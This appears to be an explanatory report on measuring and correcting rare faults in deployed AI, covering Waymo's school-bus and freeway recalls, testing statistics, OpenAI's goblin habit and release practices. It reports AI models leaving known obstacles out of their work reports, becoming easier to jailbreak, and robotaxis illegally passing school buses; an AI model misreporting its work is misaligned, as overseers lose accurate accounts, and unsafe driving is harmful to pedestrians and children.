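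Those five cases are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because the rollout continued until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. That does not explain the later violations. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that Austin had counted a 20th citation by 1 December. The city had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

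In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A parking-lot test can show whether a car recognises different models of bus, but it is less useful for finding faults that depend on traffic, and four hours is very little time to find a rare fault.

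The district also asked Waymo to stop operating during the morning and afternoon hours when students ride the buses. Waymo refused, believing the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

### A wrong answer on 12 January 2026

In one of the later violations, the car acted correctly at first. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

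At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

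Waymo's remote assistance staff normally give advice and do not steer. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Together they worked about 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of the more than 400,000 weekly rides, even if they spent all their time assisting. Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving on US roads. In rare cases, US staff could tell a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

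*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes what seven driverless-car companies said about the remote workers who advise their cars. All seven refused to disclose how often the workers help, and all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff doubt that claim because of the Austin case.

The wording of the car's question supports that doubt. A car can reject advice to drive forward if its sensors detect a pedestrian in the way. Here the car was asking about the fact that would have required it to stay stopped, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. Software could treat a "No" more cautiously, for example by asking a second person whenever the car's cameras detect a possible stop arm. This would add some waiting time, and two people looking at the same poor image could make the same mistake.

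Markey's staff also ask whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for US centres. A delay that short would hardly matter for a bus standing still with its signals on. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

A wrong answer can also mislead the engineers who later review the log. If they assume remote workers' answers are correct, they will conclude that the car checked with a human and properly passed an inactive bus. If the answer becomes training data, the next version learns from a false label. In this case, the cameras on the bus provided a separate record.

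According to Education Week (2026), the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, after Austin had documented 23 incidents. The investigation covers the January case and the similar ones in Austin.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo completed the fix, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It says most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query can lead the agency to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

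Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the fix worked fairly well. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer. The fleet's weekly mileage also doubled between October 2025 and February 2026. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix, at two million miles a week, and 30 incidents in the 30 school weeks after it, at four million. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.25 per million miles.

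Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so the public cannot do this calculation with the real figures. Miles are also a crude measure, since a car that drives only at night may never encounter a school bus. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and incidents per encounter would be a much better measure. Even if that rate fell after the fix, some of the later incidents may have involved faults that the fix was never meant to address, such as the remote worker's answer.

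Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. Even so, Austin's cameras had caught Waymo cars 24 times in about five months, so several months of school without a citation would be a real improvement.

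Waymo also says that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and that the school-bus fault described in the recall caused no collisions. These figures help show how dangerous the cars are overall, but not how often they break the school-bus rule. People break it too, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. Checking Waymo's claim to do better than people would require the number of violations per encounter with a school bus for both.

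### Keeping cars off roads they cannot handle

Until engineers fix a software error, an operator can prevent it by keeping its cars out of the situations where it occurs. Waymo did this on freeways in 2026, as it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could keep better track of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some of the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and others gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily help with either problem.

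Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Correcting the software took six weeks from the May events, but the restriction reduced the danger within a day. Waymo lost some freeway trips as a result, just as it would have lost rides by stopping during school hours in Austin. Waymo also made operational changes on 20 April to address a separate fault involving flooded roads, which it later reported to NHTSA as a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

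Regulators can also restrict where driverless cars operate. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The June update had evidently not covered every way into a closed lane, and Waymo was still developing a remedy when it announced the new recalls.

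## How much use it takes to find a rare error and show it is fixed

Almost a year after Waymo put its school-bus fix in every car, NHTSA was still asking whether it had worked. In any AI system, it is hard to tell whether a rare error has been fixed. If an error occurs once in 10,000 uses, a hundred clean uses after a fix are almost no evidence that the fix worked, because the faulty version would also have had a 99% chance of producing no errors in a hundred uses.

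### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a certain error with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is an independent trial. The chance of n uses without the error is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, a team needs a clean run so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were p:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

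n ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without the error, according to the statistical *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, it takes about 46,000. A test that allows one error needs about 47,000 uses at 95% confidence.

The rule also shows how little a small test can prove. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had 120 test attempts per task, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. Those attempts came from only two robots. If one had a badly calibrated camera, all 60 of its attempts would share that fault and count for less than 60 independent trials.

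The calculation so far assumes that people or software notice every error. If they notice only a share d, noticed errors occur at a rate of pd, and the team needs about 3/(pd) uses. The table applies this to an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

| System | Pace | Share of errors noticed | Uses needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1 million conversations a day | All | 30,000 | 43 minutes |
| Chatbot | 1 million conversations a day | 1% | 3 million | 3 days |
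| One robot | 20 tasks an hour | All | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 96 robots | 1,920 tasks an hour | All | 30,000 | About 16 hours |

The popular chatbot gets enough use within days, even if its users miss 99% of the errors, while a single robot would need two months of nonstop work. The time for 96 robots is optimistic, since the real fleet made about 24 attempts a minute when it packed phones. At that rate, 30,000 attempts would take 21 hours.

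In practice, companies rarely know d, the share of errors that users report. Suppose a team believes that users report 10% of errors, so it waits for 300,000 conversations without a report. If users actually report only 1%, a chatbot with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations would still have a 74% chance of getting no reports, and the team would mistake very weak evidence for strong evidence.

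### More false alarms than errors

An AI detector that checks every case can raise the share of errors a company notices. But when errors are rare, most of the cases it flags will be fine. If 100 out of a million conversations contain an error, a detector that catches 90% of errors finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is an actual error. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding those 90 errors.

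A detector that caught every error would find only ten more. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave about 100 false alarms. A second detector, as accurate as the first but with independent mistakes, could do nearly as well by checking the flagged conversations. The conversations flagged by both would include 81 real errors and about 100 false alarms. Two detectors built on similar models would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

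The number of flags is also a poor way to tell whether a fix worked. If a fix removes 90 of the 100 errors, the detector would raise about 10,010 flags in the next million conversations instead of 10,090. The number of false alarms varies by around 100 per million conversations by chance alone, so an engineer watching the total would probably miss the improvement. Checking a random 1,000 flags from each period would give much better evidence, because it would turn up about nine real errors before the fix and one after it.

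### Comparing two versions

Many updates only make a common complaint slightly less common, which a company usually measures with an A/B test. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a rule of thumb for the size of such a test. Each group needs 16σ²/θ² observations, where σ² is the variance within a group and θ is the difference the team wants to detect. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a user sends a dissatisfied reply, the variance is p(1 − p). Writing the difference as δ,

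n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ².

The 16 comes from two common choices. The team accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. This requires δ to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, √(2p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ², and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

Composer's A/B test found a 3.13% relative fall in dissatisfied follow-ups. If the starting rate was 5%, the new rate would be about 4.84%, and detecting that difference would take about 310,000 interactions in each group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

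Small test sets can therefore miss real changes. With an error rate of about 4%, a test on Keeta's 559 simulated conversations could reliably detect only changes of about 3.3 percentage points or more. Running both versions on the same conversations can detect somewhat smaller changes than the formula suggests, because differences in difficulty then affect both versions equally.

Partial fixes for rare errors are especially hard to measure. If a fix halves an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 640,000 uses in each group. That is more than twenty times the 30,000 error-free uses needed to show a drop when a fix eliminates the error.

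All these numbers are too low when the same people use the system repeatedly. A user who is hard to please may send several dissatisfied replies, which are not independent evidence about the model. If each user contributes ten interactions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample size rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 590,000 per group in the Composer example. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a more general formula for users who contribute different numbers of interactions.

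Stopping a test early because the results look good also greatly increases the risk of a false positive, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024). A team that checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. Using a stricter standard at every check brings the risk back to 5%, but the team then has to plan for roughly 30% more data.

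Frequent releases create a similar risk even if nobody stops a test early. Suppose a company tests five new checkpoints a day, and none is better or worse than the last. At the usual 5% significance level, half of the false positives will look like improvements, so the company will mistake a checkpoint for an improvement about once every eight days.

Some effects also appear only after the test ends, such as when a shopper discovers that a television lacks a promised feature. If only half of the complaints arrive before the test ends, both the complaint rate and the difference between versions look half as large, and the test needs roughly twice as much use. A longer test would capture more complaints, but both versions would have to stay unchanged until it ended.

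### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

Fatal crashes are so rare that for years nobody could collect enough driving data to judge a driverless fleet's death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than that. This would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

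Real fleets have failures, and buyers and regulators may want to know whether the cars are safer than human drivers, not just as safe. A fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one, which would take the same 100 cars some 500 years. Google's driverless cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

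Waymo's fleet is now far larger than the one in the example. At the four million miles a week it was driving in February 2026, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the cars' crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

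| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The evidence is still strong because the difference is so large. Smaller differences take more miles to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating 20% fewer reported injuries would take 161 million miles, which Waymo has now passed. Waymo still does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in them.

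The human figures are estimates, and a fair comparison depends on adjusting them properly. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. It does not do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better on those measures. The mileage data for human drivers do not allow an adjustment for time of day.

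An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Neither result applies to every road. Analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

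Averages over all crashes can also hide a specific weakness. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, they would have had 169 and had 88, a much smaller improvement.

### What an update does to old evidence

The 271 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. On that view, every update resets the mileage to zero. To show that a new release causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take three and a half weeks. To show the same for deaths, it would have to leave the software unchanged for 16 months.

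Waymo combines all its releases in the crash statistics because each release alone has too few miles for a reliable comparison. This is a fair way to measure how safe the service has been, but it isn't a good way to judge the newest release. If an update made serious crashes ten times as common, four weeks of driving would add about two crashes to the three on record, and the overall reduction would fall only from 95% to 92%. Waymo therefore relies on a separate safety review to decide whether each release is ready.

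More frequent updates leave less evidence about each version. If a company's chatbot has a million conversations a day and gets a new checkpoint every five hours, each version has about 208,000 conversations. If people would notice every instance of a certain error and they notice none, the company can rule out a rate above about 1 in 69,000. If they would notice only 1% of instances, it can rule out only rates above about 1 in 700. To learn about rarer errors, it has to combine evidence from several versions and assume that they behave alike.

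How much the evidence from an old version counts after an update depends on how confident the engineers are that the update did no harm. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked this out for a driverless car in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the old version is a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The engineers then update the software, and the assessor wants the same assurance about the new version.

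| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A new version that is probably no worse can need more miles than the old one did, because the method always assumes the least favourable case that fits the assessor's beliefs. If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse, the method assumes a 20% chance that the old version was almost perfect and the update made the car just bad enough to fail the standard. The old version's clean record is exactly what this case would produce, so it cannot reduce the doubt. Past a certain point, more clean miles by the old version increase the number the new one needs, because they make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is worse.

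The calculation also assumes that the assessor has no separate reason to trust the new version. If engineers can show directly that it is well designed, the least favourable case becomes less plausible and the requirement should fall. The figure of 170 million miles therefore depends on these assumptions, but the rise from 19 million shows how many miles a modest doubt about an update can add.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. They apply a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. If we are 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 such scenarios in summer. Further winter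 driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. They leave software changes for later work.

How much confidence an update deserves should depend on what it changes. Waymo's school-bus fix changed one priority, so engineers could examine the few situations where that priority matters. Retraining Composer adjusts all of the model's weights, so a change meant to improve edits could affect anything else the model does. But two neighbouring checkpoints are probably much more alike than two models trained from scratch, so discarding all the evidence from the earlier one would be wasteful.

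### What replays and simulations can replace

A simulator can test a new version on rare situations without waiting for them to happen again. Suppose one taxi ride in 1,000 involves a stopped school bus, and Waymo wants to show that its cars illegally pass a stopped bus on fewer than one ride in a million. On the road, this would take three million rides without a violation, or about seven and a half weeks at 400,000 rides a week. Only about 3,000 of those rides would involve a stopped bus, so a simulator can run 3,000 bus encounters and leave out the other rides.

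This saves a lot of time, but the result depends on the estimate of how often cars meet a bus being right and on the simulated encounters resembling real ones. If the simulator leaves out remote assistance, for example, no number of clean runs can rule out the kind of mistake the worker in Michigan made. The encounters also have to be varied, because 3,000 slightly altered copies of one recording do not amount to 3,000 independent trials.

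Simulation can also provide evidence about crashes that are too rare to study on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat those human errors. But every scene began with a human error, so the test could not reveal crashes that the software might cause in ways a person would not.

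Replaying old requests to a chatbot works best for testing single answers. A company can give a new version thousands of these requests and check whether a known error returns, though someone must still judge the answers. After the first answer, the recorded user cannot react to what the new version does. A simulated user can continue the conversation, but Jackson and colleagues point out that simulation introduces its own errors.

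If engineers keep adjusting a model until it handles a recorded case correctly, passing that case no longer shows that the underlying fault is gone. To show that, they need to test the model on other examples of the same fault that they did not use while making the fix.

Simulated tests can replace some, but not all, of the driving a new version needs by giving engineers better reasons to trust it. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, raising confidence in an update from 80% to 99% cuts the further driving needed from 170 million miles to 19 million. At four million miles a week, that driving would take five weeks instead of ten months. But 99% confidence is hard to reach. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release before deployment, yet its August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault.

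## Changing a deployed system: instructions, retraining, release and rollback

The more of a system a correction changes, the longer it usually takes and the more testing it needs. Engineers can rewrite the model's instructions, add a filter around it, fix the documents and tools it uses, or change its weights. The times below are rough because companies seldom publish them.

| Where the correction goes | Typical time | Who gets it | Common side effect | How to undo it |
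|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Hours | Users of one product | The model applies the instruction where it doesn't fit | Delete the text |
| Filter | Hours to days | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Harmless answers disappear | Switch it off |
| Documents, memory or tools | Hours to days | Users whose requests depend on them | Other features that use the same tool may break | Restore the earlier copy |
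| Small trained adapter | Hours to days | Users whose requests load it | It may not fit the next base model | Stop loading it |
| New post-training | Hours to months | Everyone using the model | Unrelated behaviour changes | Return to the old checkpoint |
| Next base model | Months | Everyone who moves to it | Almost any behaviour may change | Keep the old model running |

### Corrections outside the weights

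A model processes its system prompt with every request, so a new instruction takes effect immediately. OpenAI added an instruction this way to limit the harm from the GPT-4o update before rolling it back.

OpenAI did something similar in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Citing OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, a model might hand over its work without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The tendency is still in the weights, so it may reappear when someone uses the models without those instructions.

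A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. It works even when the model fails to follow its instructions, but it can also block harmless text. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Retraining the model would not have fixed this, because the model was able to write the name.

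Some answers are wrong because the model was given incorrect or outdated information. If a shop changes its refund policy, it can edit the policy document, and the model will use the new rules in the next conversation. In the dessert chat, Keeta's order-lookup tool returned the wrong order, and the tool needed repair regardless of any change to the model. Engineers can check and reverse such corrections easily, but the corrections don't help when the model reads the right document and draws the wrong conclusion.

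### Corrections to the weights

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original ones alone. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a large table of weights W becomes

W + BA,

where A and B are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With A at 8 × 4,096 and B at 4,096 × 8, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Leaving out BA restores the original model exactly, and a company can load the adapter for one customer or one kind of task.

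An adapter depends on the base weights W it was trained with. Apple lets developers train adapters for its on-device language model, and says each adapter works with only one version of that model. Developers therefore have to retrain and retest all their adapters for each new version.

The advantage of new post-training is that it can change any of a model's behaviours. Each update took Keeta one to four weeks, and takes Composer about five hours. The main risk is that training that improves one behaviour can damage another. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI found that the models had become easier to *jailbreak*, meaning that a cleverly written request could get them to break their safety rules. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which partly fixed the problem. Stricter limits like these may also cause models to refuse some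 legitimate requests.

Engineers can change the most when they train the next base model. OpenAI attributes better behaviour in GPT-6 Astra to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI made so many changes at once, the comparison can't show which of them helped.

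Users may have to wait for a correction of this size. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, chief executive Sam Altman said there was more work to do on making the models nice to work with, and that the company would prioritise it in upcoming releases (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Developers can instruct a model to supply a missing progress report, but it is much harder to write an instruction that gives the model a better sense of what people want.

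### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words. The check showed that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the increase did not look especially alarming at the time. A single use of "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, and no test score had dropped.

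The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, which explained some of the model's mentions of goblins. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI had Codex compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

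This did not remove the goblins that appeared when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that the words became more frequent during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although only answers with the prompt earned the reward. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other.

Reused training data probably made this worse. Companies often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples in the supervised training of a later model. If the reward favours answers that mention goblins, the examples mention them more often than the model's ordinary writing does. The next model learns from these examples to mention goblins more often, and its answers become examples for the model after that.

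A hypothetical extreme case shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose a model uses the word "goblin" in 1% of its answers. It writes four answers to each task, and an answer containing the word is always selected if there is one. The word then appears in 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of the selected answers. A second model that imitates the selected answers uses the word 3.9% of the time, and the same selection raises the share to 15%. OpenAI's reward favored the word less consistently, so the real growth would have been slower.

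OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company has not published an experiment that trains one model with the Nerdy reward and another without it, so it is uncertain how much each step contributed. The best evidence that the habit had spread is that GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

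OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction never to bring up goblins, pigeons or any other creature that was not "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction.

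A stopgap was the sensible choice here. Suppose each model takes four months from the start of training to release, and work on the next one starts when the last is finished. If engineers find a fault in the training data one month in, they can start again and lose that month, or carry on and leave the full correction to the next model, seven months away. Few companies would restart a large training run to fix a figure of speech, though they might well do so to fix a dangerous fault.

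OpenAI took about four months to trace the source of the goblins, much longer than it took to suppress them in Codex. It had the first measurement within weeks of the GPT-5.1 launch, but the total count did not show where the words came from. Breaking that count down by personality might have revealed the source in November, if the words were already concentrated in one personality by then. The company says the investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour.

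### Testing before release

A *regression test* checks whether a new version has brought back an old fault. The collection of tests grows with every fault a company fixes. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks that testers had found earlier, then used automated attackers to look for new ones.

These tests are slow partly because a model's answers vary, so each test has to be run many times. If an unchanged model passes each of 1,000 tests 99% of the time, about ten will fail by chance in any run. A real fault might lower one test's pass rate from 99% to 90%, and a single attempt would miss it nine times in ten. With 20 attempts, that test would fail about twice on average instead of 0.2 times, which is a useful warning but not proof. Running all 1,000 tests 20 times, at Composer 2.5's average of 6.7 minutes per task, would take about 2,200 hours of agent work, or a little over two hours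 on a thousand computers.

Only some tests can block a release. In early 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress. A company that adds more blocking tests will catch more faults but also delay more good versions by mistake, so each new test has to be fairly reliable.

Trial users find problems that nobody thought to test for. Early users of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too early and wrote confusing summaries (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). In one case, a coding project performed worse after several days of attempted improvements, which an afternoon's trial would have missed.

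OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. If so, part of the trial feedback was about a version that most customers never used, and outsiders had at most four days to try the final version. A company can avoid this by freezing the model before the trial starts, but then it has to run another trial if it fixes any problems the reviewers find.

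### Staged release and rollback

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users (The Next Web, 2026). Releasing to a small group first limits the harm a bad version can do, but rare faults take longer to find.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, a new version mishandles one in 1,000 of them, and users report 1% of those. The company recognises the problem after five reports and then needs a day to roll the version back. Users will have 500 bad conversations before the company receives five reports, however many people have the new version.

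| Share of users with the new version | Time to collect five reports | Bad conversations before the fifth report | Bad conversations during the rollback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Half a day | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 50 days | 500 | 10 | 510 |

A small first stage prevents nearly all of the harm done while the company is reacting to a fault, but none of the harm done before it notices the fault. It works very well for a fault that appears in one in ten conversations. With the rare fault in the table, a company that expands from 1% of users to everyone after two days will usually have received no reports by then. Automatic monitoring helps because it raises the share of faults that someone notices. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra broadly for misaligned behaviour, and The Next Web describes safety systems that can pause or stop the model's work.

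A rollback is quick only if the company has kept the old version ready to run. It brings back the old version's faults, including any security holes that were fixed in the new one. Developers may have rewritten their instructions to suit the new model, and those can work badly with the old one. Restoring an agent's earlier weights also does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending the wrong email or deleting a file.

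Sometimes there is no good version to return to. The goblin metaphors became more common over several generations of a model that was improving in most other ways, so rolling back to a version without them would have been much worse for users than an occasional silly metaphor.

### Small versions and large ones

Bundling many changes into one release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, makes faults harder to trace, even if each change passed its own tests. A fault may appear only when two particular changes are combined, and ten changes have 45 possible pairs.

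If one of 16 changes in a release causes a fault, engineers can find that change by building a version with half of them, checking whether the fault remains, and halving the suspect group again. This takes four rounds of training and testing. If a release has only one change, engineers don't need this search because a new fault probably comes from that change.

One drawback of small releases is that slow tests can't keep up. If a careful human review takes three days and a new checkpoint appears every five hours, reviewers can examine about one version in fourteen. The rest go out with only automatic tests.

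The other drawback is gradual drift. Suppose each version uses a phrase 5% more often than the last. Comparing neighbouring versions probably won't reveal the change, but after 20 versions the phrase is 2.7 times as common. At Composer's pace, 20 versions take about four days. A company that releases often should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version, and still run an occasional candidate through the slow tests.

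### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Companies that run chatbots mostly decide for themselves how quickly to release changes. Keeta released five new versions of its support agent in less than 90 days. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to one normally needs another review. On the most common route, called 510(k), the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions.

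A *predetermined change control plan* lets a company make planned changes to a medical device without a new FDA submission for each one. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and install them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new submission.

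Suppose a company makes a program that warns nurses when an adult patient is about to get worse. Under its update plan, the company will retrain the program every three months on new hospital records, and each version must catch at least 90% of emergencies in a fixed test without raising more false alarms. The company can immediately release a version that catches 93% and raises fewer false alarms. It could not immediately release a version for children, because the plan and the original review covered only adults.

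Under such a plan, reviewers assess the test that every version must pass instead of each version. This suits faults that people can foresee and measure. In 2025, nobody at OpenAI would have thought to include a limit on goblins in a plan, and a medical program can develop an equally unexpected behavior with worse consequences.

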